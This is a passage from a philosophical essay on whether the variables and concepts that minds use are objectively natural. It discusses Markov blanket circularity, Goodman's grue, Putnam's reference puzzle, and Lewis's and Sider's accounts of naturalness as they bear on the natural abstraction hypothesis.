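The hammer belongs to both blankets, although nobody would call it part of the patient's boundary. Without it, the blanket wouldn't make the command independent of the outside world. Suppose that commands and hammer blows each occur 10% of the time, independently, and either makes the neurons fire. Given that the neurons fired, the probability of a command is 53%, but it falls to 10% if the hammer is also known to have struck.

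We could remove the hammer from the blanket by drawing a more detailed graph. The hammer stretches a tendon, and a sensory nerve then carries a signal to the spine, so the nerve signal would take the hammer's place. But this moves the boundary inside the body, and a still more detailed graph would move it again. Bruineberg and colleagues cite a remark by the philosopher Michael Anderson that there is always a cause closer to the brain, down to the ions at the last gate. Where the blanket lies therefore depends on how much detail someone puts in the graph.

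Marco Facchin states the circularity most directly, in *There is no “inference within a model”* (2022). A blanket is defined as the blanket of some variable or set of variables, so we must identify that set first. Examining every possible set would avoid having to choose one, but it would find far too many blankets. The knee-jerk graph has seven variables (the doctor's intention is the seventh), which gives 126 ways to choose some but not all of them as the interior. Each choice has a blanket, though some blankets include all the remaining variables.

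Adding the free energy principle doesn't narrow the search enough. Bruineberg and colleagues note that researchers have used it to describe the Earth's climate and even the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates a steam engine's speed. Spector and Graham (2022) add that the principle does not itself identify any macrovariables or microvariables. A realist about blankets needs a principled reason to start from one model instead of another, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that once there is such a reason, the blanket contributes little. The same criticism applies to natural latents.

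### Replies to the circularity objection

Friston replied in *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors* (2022) that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same thing in different settings. He agreed that no blanket is privileged, but denied that this makes blankets arbitrary, because a system can have many real boundaries at once, nested at every scale. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Seth, Korbak and Tschantz also resist the sharp distinction and prefer a continuum between blankets as tools and as real boundaries.

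In their response, *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues maintain that the two kinds of blanket differ mathematically. For instance, a system's present state separates its past from its future, so it is an ordinary Markov blanket. But Friston and his co-authors don't count it as a blanket in their own theory, which requires extra assumptions about which variables influence which. This is a good reply to the claim that the two kinds are identical, but it doesn't refute Friston's point that boundaries can be both numerous and real.

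Casper Hesp's commentary *Spatiotemporal constraints of causality* (2022) suggests a physical way to reduce the number of choices. Hesp argues that if interactions are local and different parts of a system settle at sufficiently different speeds, any variable that shares an effect with the interior also acts on the interior directly. The troublesome third group in the definition then disappears, leaving only direct causes and effects in the blanket. As in Riedel's work on branches, locality does the most to make the boundary less arbitrary.

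Observers might also find their own boundaries, without a theorist to draw them. Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado (2022) argue in *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* that an agent needs a model of its boundary to work out the consequences of its actions, and they place the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". In another commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' article, Daniel Yon and Philip Corlett propose that people learn what they control by intervening and watching what changes. For example, someone who sees several cursors on a screen can wiggle the mouse to find theirs. This physical process requires no prior list of what belongs to the self. But its result depends on the available tools, and Yon and Corlett note that people with psychosis may draw the boundary in unusual places.

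A defender can then accept the circle and ask only for consistency. The division of the world must contain observers who, using the senses and actions it gives them, find that same division useful. Such a condition is not wrong in itself, since the equation x = cos x has x on both sides and exactly one solution, about 0.74. But x = x² has two, so we have to ask how many consistent divisions there are. Wolfram meets the same difficulty in locating observers in the ruliad. He calls the problem "seemingly circular" and proposes to escape it with further assumptions, such as that observers are large compared with the elements of space but tiny compared with the whole.

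Different boundaries can be consistent in our world. A cell and the person it belongs to each have a boundary and respond to their surroundings. A critic put a harder case to Wentworth, observing that a person together with their phone is also a fairly predictable system. Wentworth replied that good prediction isn't enough, because a natural level of description should also be self-contained, as the equations of fluid flow are. He expected few such levels to lie close to the usual concept of a human, but he hasn't shown this.

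These alternatives pose only a limited threat to convergence because they all divide the same space. The cell, the person and the person with a phone are different regions of that space, and an observer who starts with one can usually learn about the others. Two divisions that cut across each other, like the dual descriptions of the Ising model, would be a greater threat. Each could have its own compact observers, and both groups would satisfy the consistency condition.

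Nobody has shown whether our world has a second division of this kind with observers in it. Gell-Mann and Hartle left open whether there is more than one set of approximately classical variables. In 1996 Fay Dowker and Adrian Kent showed that the rules of Gell-Mann and Hartle's approach allow many descriptions that match the familiar world up to now and then cease to be classical, so the rules don't select the familiar description by themselves. Most of these other descriptions would be useless to an observer, so they aren't rival worlds with their own inhabitants.

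A second population of observers would be practically impossible for us to meet, because its signals would be spread thinly across our space and look like noise. Wentworth could therefore restrict the hypothesis to observers who share our division. Those observers would still include any AI system that people build, because its data would come from cameras, microphones and human writing, which record events in ordinary places.

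## Could some properties be natural in themselves?

Some metaphysicians hold that certain properties mark real similarities between things, regardless of what anyone measures, wants or says. The philosopher David Lewis called them natural properties. If they exist, some variables could be right for every observer, and critics could no longer say that a list of variables always reflects someone's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains that the opposite of "natural" in this technical sense is "arbitrary" or "gerrymandered", not "artificial". Much of the case for natural properties rests on two puzzles, one about prediction and one about meaning.

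### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman's artificial colour word "grue" comes from a puzzle he published in 1955. In a version with the date moved forward to 2100, an object is grue if someone examines it before then and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Exchanging the two colours gives the definition of "bleen".

Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, those that people first examine in 2100 will be green. If all emeralds are grue, they will be blue. Both hypotheses predict the observations so far with certainty, so the evidence leaves the odds between them where they started, however many emeralds we examine:

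P(all green | data) / P(all grue | data) = P(all green) / P(all grue)

Logic alone doesn't favour "green" and "blue" over "grue" and "bleen". The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would also need a date to define a green object, as one that is grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise. Let one bit record whether an object is green or blue, and another whether someone examines it before 2100. The grue bit is the XOR of the two, and the colour bit is the XOR of the grue bit and the date bit.

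The puzzle only partly applies to natural latents. Suppose two gems from the same mine always have the same colour, which is equally likely to be green or blue, and a separate coin flip for each gem decides whether someone examines it before 2100. The colour is a one-bit natural latent. An observer who records when each gem is examined and whether it is grue or bleen can work out the colours and so find the same latent. But this result depends on the assumption that gems from one mine share a colour. An observer who assumed that they were either all grue or all bleen would find a different natural latent. The puzzle therefore applies to the choice of probability distribution, which the definition of a natural latent takes as given.

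Goodman's own solution was that we should make predictions with "green" because people have long used it that way, while nobody has used "grue". This makes the right variables depend on the history of human language, so it gives no reason to expect other minds to share them.

### Swapping cats and cherries

In the late 1970s, Hilary Putnam posed a puzzle about what words refer to. Suppose the world contains only a cat called Tabby, a mat and a cherry, and Tabby is asleep on the mat. We can reinterpret the language by exchanging the cat and the cherry throughout. "Tabby" now refers to the cherry, "cat" and "asleep" apply to the cherry, and "on" relates the cherry to the mat. "Tabby is asleep on the mat" is still true, and so is every other sentence that was true before. With ten objects there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign the references this way, counting the original. If the truth of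 our sentences were all that determined reference, nothing would make "cat" refer to cats rather than to cherries.

The problem gets worse if we drop the requirement to start from a correct interpretation. Sider (2022) points out in *Dasgupta's Detonation* that "All cows are mammals" is true if "cow" refers to jelly beans and "mammal" refers to a set that includes them. With enough reassignments of this kind, almost any consistent theory is true of almost any world that contains enough things. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose an ideal scientific theory might be false.

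An obvious answer is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that this is just more theory, since we can reinterpret the word "cause" too. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) thinks this reply confuses a constraint on reference with a description of that constraint. If causes fix reference, they do so whether or not anyone has a theory about it.

Researchers who look for an algorithm's variables inside a neural network have a similar problem. If their alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, they can find any algorithm in almost any network. They have to restrict the maps, much as Lewis wants to restrict what words can refer to.

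### Lewis's answer

Lewis looks for the restriction in the things referred to, not in their causal links to speakers. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous. Ten objects therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 properties between them. Any two of them share 256 of these properties, both lack another 256, and differ on the remaining 512. By this count every pair is equally similar, so two electrons have no more in common than an electron and a piano.

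Lewis accounts for real similarity by singling out a small minority of properties as perfectly natural. Things resemble each other by sharing these properties and get their causal powers from them. There are just enough of them to describe the world completely. Lewis leaves it to physicists to discover them, and suggests mass, charge, and the "colour" and "flavour" of quarks as examples.

Other properties are natural to some degree, and they are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to the perfectly natural ones. Lewis ranks being silver above being metal, followed by being green, being grue and, far below, belonging to an utterly miscellaneous class. He also ranks objects, comparing a cat named Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of air and whatever else is a few steps behind him. Bruce is a much better candidate for what a name refers to, because the density and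 chemical composition of matter change abruptly at his edges.

On this view, which philosophers call reference magnetism, the correct interpretation of a language best balances making people's theories true with giving their words natural referents. This counts against Putnam's swaps, which give words less natural referents. If we exchange every cat with a cherry, for example, "animal" has to apply to those cherries and to every animal except cats. Lewis accepts that some ambiguity will remain, since rabbits are at most slightly more natural than undetached rabbit parts.

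Thoughts need interpreting, just as words do. Suppose we describe an agent by giving each possible world a probability and a value for how much the agent wants that world to be the real one. Two worlds might match in everything the agent will ever observe or do, but one is full of suffering in the places the agent never sees. Here are two interpretations, with invented numbers.

| Interpretation | Ordinary world | World with unseen suffering | Expected value |
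|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | probability 0.9, value 10 | probability 0.1, value 0 | 9 |
| Perverse | probability 0.1, value 0 | probability 0.9, value 10 | 9 |

According to the perverse interpretation, the agent expects unseen suffering and welcomes it. Both interpretations justify the same behaviour, so we can't tell which is correct by watching the agent. Lewis solves this by presuming that agents have reasonable beliefs and desires, and that these concern fairly natural properties, such as green rather than grue. The example is awkward for anyone who, like Wentworth, hopes to identify the concepts an AI system uses, because the system's behaviour will fit many accounts of what it believes and wants.

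Sider extended naturalness beyond properties in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011). He calls what the best descriptions capture "structure", and applies the term to logical words such as "and" and "there is" as well as to predicates. This would fill a gap in the debate with Putnam, who lets logical words keep their usual meanings but, Lewis complains, never explains how they got them.

Sider's extension also affects the length of definitions. Defining grue takes a sentence with two clauses if the only basic logical words are "and", "or" and "not", but it would take a single step if XOR were also basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* acknowledge that the permitted ways of building complex predicates may significantly change which properties rank as more natural. On Sider's view, facts about the world determine which logical words are basic, so nobody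 has to choose them.

### How long is the definition of a tree?

Coarse-grainings are useful to the extent that they leave out microphysical detail, so hardly any macrovariable will be perfectly natural. Temperature and "tree" can be natural only if their definitions are short.

Temperature has one, at least in a simple gas. For N single atoms of mass m, with speeds vᵢ measured relative to the gas as a whole,

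T = (m / 3Nk) Σ vᵢ²

where k is Boltzmann's constant. However, this definition has rivals of the same length. Changing the exponent from 2 to 1 or 4 gives the sum of the speeds or of their fourth powers, which are just as easy to define. In equilibrium the rivals do no harm, because the temperature determines their average values. Away from equilibrium they behave differently. Suppose an atom with a speed of 2 hits an identical atom at rest, and the two fly off at right angles to each other, each with a speed of √2.

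| Quantity | Before the collision | After the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of speeds | 2 | 2.83 |
| Sum of squared speeds | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 16 | 8 |

Only the sum of squares stays the same, because it is proportional to the energy. Temperature is a better summary than the alternatives because energy is conserved, not because of the length of its definition.

"Tree" needs a much longer definition than "temperature". A dictionary might define a tree as a tall plant with a woody stem, but we then have to define wood. Wood consists largely of cellulose, a chain of identical units with 21 atoms each. Listing which atoms in one unit are bonded to each other takes about 190 bits. The definition must also cover the other ingredients of wood, the structure of cells, and what makes something a plant. Nobody has written all this out, but several thousand bits seems a cautious guess.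 Even if only a minute fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits were meaningful definitions, an astronomical number of other properties would have shorter definitions than "tree".

One of these rivals is the total speed of the molecules that were in the left half of a box last Tuesday. Given a box of gas, we can define this total with a sum of speeds, a dividing line and a date, and it takes only 42 bits to pick out one day from the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang. If we measure naturalness by definition length, this useless sum is therefore far more natural than a tree, but under the natural abstraction hypothesis the tree should be more natural.

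A defender of Lewis can reply that length is only one consideration. Lewis says that a property is more natural if it belongs only to things with clear boundaries, which trees have. Sider would also consider whether a property appears in simple and powerful generalisations. Many such generalisations are about trees, and none is about last Tuesday's sum. This is a much better test, but it ranks macrovariables by how they help to describe the world's behaviour, as the criteria based on dynamics did. It also requires someone to decide which generalisations count as powerful.

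The length of a definition also depends on the starting vocabulary. Lewis's demand for a complete description without redundancy doesn't determine that vocabulary, since the positions of two particles satisfy it and so do the sum and difference of those positions. A standard theorem about computation limits this dependence. If two languages can each express any computation, the shortest definitions in one are longer than those in the other by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. If that program is short, it makes little difference for a concept as complicated as "tree". But the definitions of green and grue differ by only about the length of the program, so the theorem doesn't establish which is shorter.

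### Why should thinkers care about natural properties?

The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta challenged Lewis's approach in 2018 by asking what is so valuable about naturalness. As Sider presents the argument, we can define "shmatural" properties, which stand to natural ones as grue stands to green. We can also define "shmeference", a relation that favours shmatural properties as reference favours natural ones. We then need a reason to prefer reference to shmeference. It isn't enough for Lewis to say that favouring natural properties is part of what reference is, because favouring shmatural ones is equally part of what shmeference is. Dasgupta is content with a reason based on human practices, like Goodman's. Lewis and Sider can't accept that, because they hold that the value of natural properties doesn't depend on people.

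Sider replies with an account of objectivity. Some people call a cocktail made with sour apple liqueur a martini, but purists don't. Their dispute isn't objective, because "martini" could serve the same purpose in the language with either meaning. Suppose that Mars has exactly one atom of lithium, and someone defines "lithium-minus" as all lithium except that atom. Whether Mars has lithium shouldn't be a matter of convention just because people could use "lithium" to mean lithium-minus. In Sider's theory, the question is still objective because the artificial meaning is less natural than the ordinary one.

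This gives the right answer about lithium, but it uses naturalness to explain why naturalness matters. Someone who preferred shmatural properties could offer the same defence by replacing each term with its shmatural counterpart. Sider accepts that any reply to Dasgupta must eventually dismiss the parallel facts about shmatural properties as irrelevant.

Dasgupta asks how thinkers ought to describe the world. Convergence requires a reason why they would in fact describe it with similar concepts, and evolution supplies part of one. If some animals had expected ripe fruit to change colour on a particular day thousands of years ago, most would have gone hungry soon afterwards. But evolution can't select in this way against animals that expect the change in 2100, since they have made no mistakes yet.

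Such animals would still need some way to keep track of the date. Similarly, a camera needs a clock to sort grue objects from bleen ones, but not to sort green from blue. Because grue requires this extra machinery, there is good reason to expect evolved minds to use green. This reason depends on the resources needed to build and run a mind, and would hold even if no property were natural in Lewis's sense.

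### One ranking or several?

Lewis uses naturalness to explain similarity, laws of nature, causation, sensible prediction and reference. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, suggest that philosophers separately examine the roles naturalness is supposed to play, instead of asking whether they "accept" natural properties. One role is that the perfectly natural properties determine everything else, so that two possible worlds can't differ in any way without differing in those properties. The useful question is then how many of these roles a single ranking of properties could fill. Dorr and Hawthorne separately ask how vague the word "natural" is.

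*The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* (Weatherson 2013) distinguishes metaphysical naturalness from epistemic naturalness, which makes it rational to extend a pattern such as "all emeralds so far have been green". The two may not coincide. For example, temperature is an excellent variable for prediction, but a complete description of a gas's atoms doesn't need to include it. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires macrovariables to be natural in the epistemic sense, so even a full list of the perfectly natural properties might leave open which summaries minds should use.

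Another approach treats kinds of things as basic alongside properties. *Natural kind fundamentalism* (2026) argues that kinds and properties depend on each other in different ways. An electric charge has to belong to some kind of thing, though not necessarily the electron, whereas nothing could be an electron without the electron's charge. On this account, the naturalness of each of an electron's properties doesn't fully explain why they belong together. If trees were also a basic kind, they wouldn't need a short definition. But the argument would then need an independent way to tell which everyday categories are basic kinds, and it wouldn't cover temperature, which isn't a kind of thing.

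Philosophers also dispute whether Lewis believed in reference magnetism. Schwarz, in *Against magnetism*, argues that there is no evidence he ever did. Elsewhere, Lewis explained the meaning of language through conventions, which rest on what members of a community believe and expect of one another. Schwarz thinks that in the reply to Putnam, Lewis was showing how to solve the puzzle on Putnam's own terms. Lewis does say in that reply that it would be better to begin with beliefs and desires than with language.

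Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree, citing Lewis's letters. In one from 2001, he wrote that fairly determinate thought or language requires reference magnetism. Schwarz (2019), in *Lewis on magnetism*, answers that naturalness could constrain thoughts directly and words only through the thoughts behind them. He admits that it is harder to explain a footnote in which Lewis says that some things are by nature more eligible than others as "referents or objects of thought".

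Schwarz's reading suits the natural abstraction hypothesis better, since the hypothesis is about the concepts minds use, not only the words they exchange. But Lewis says little about exactly how naturalness constrains thought. Without those details, his account doesn't show that a mind very different from ours would have concepts like ours.

### Variable choice without metaphysics

Woodward treats the choice of variables as a scientific question. According to Rice, he approaches it in terms of means and ends. A rule for choosing variables is justified if it helps an inquiry reach its goal, such as finding causes. Woodward quotes the physicist Herbert Callen's remark that the choice of variables is often the most crucial step in solving a problem. Lewis's approach offers little advice that scientists can use now at that step, because it relies on philosophers' intuitions about what is natural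 and on a final physics that nobody has. Rice adds that assessing variables from biology by Lewis's approach seems to require reducing them to physics.

Lewis would answer that physicists are already looking for the perfectly natural properties, and that we should take their results at face value. He may be right, but even with a finished physics we might not be able to identify those properties. The Ising model, for example, has two descriptions in which the laws take the same form, so we can't tell from the laws which description uses the natural variables.

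Lewis has a stronger argument, based on laws of nature. He held that the laws belong to whichever true description of the world best combines simplicity and informativeness. But suppose we invent a predicate, F, that applies to everything in a world exactly like ours and to nothing in any other world. "Everything is F" would be extremely simple and would imply every truth. To rule this out, Lewis allows only predicates that refer to perfectly natural properties.

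Eddon and Meacham's *No Work for a Theory of Universals* looks for ways to do without this restriction, and extends the project to Lewis's accounts of causation and reference. Sider's *Accept no substitutes* (2024) defends the restriction and argues that theories of laws without it have their own problems. Sider is right that a theory of laws has to exclude F somehow. But physicists already have a practical reason to reject F, because checking whether something is F would require knowing everything about the world.

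A deflationary view, which builds on practical reasons like this one, is that "natural" means only "supports prediction and control". The table compares this meaning with definition length.

| Concept | Definition in microphysical terms | Use for prediction and control |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of a simple gas | Short | High |
| Total speed of last Tuesday's molecules | Short | Almost none |
| Tree | Very long | High |
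| Grue | Slightly longer than green's | Same predictions as green about anything examined before 2100 |

The deflationary view correctly ranks trees above last Tuesday's sum, and experiments can test its rankings. It has more trouble with grue, because predictions made with "green" and "grue" will have the same record of success until 2100. A deflationist can therefore prefer "green" only because it is simpler to use. Someone who believes in natural properties can say that green is already the better concept, but has no more evidence than the deflationist about what color emeralds will be in 2100.

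Franklin-Hall's objection to Woodward also suggests that usefulness doesn't always identify the right level of detail. Defenders of the deflationary view must also specify what an observer is trying to predict or control, and with what instruments. In the example of wages and prices, the national average price is useful for influencing wages to only one of the two regional governments, so on this view it is natural for that government's purposes but not for the other's. On Lewis's theory, the average would be equally natural for both governments because it would be ranked by its distance from microphysics, but neither government could learn from that ranking whether the average would help.
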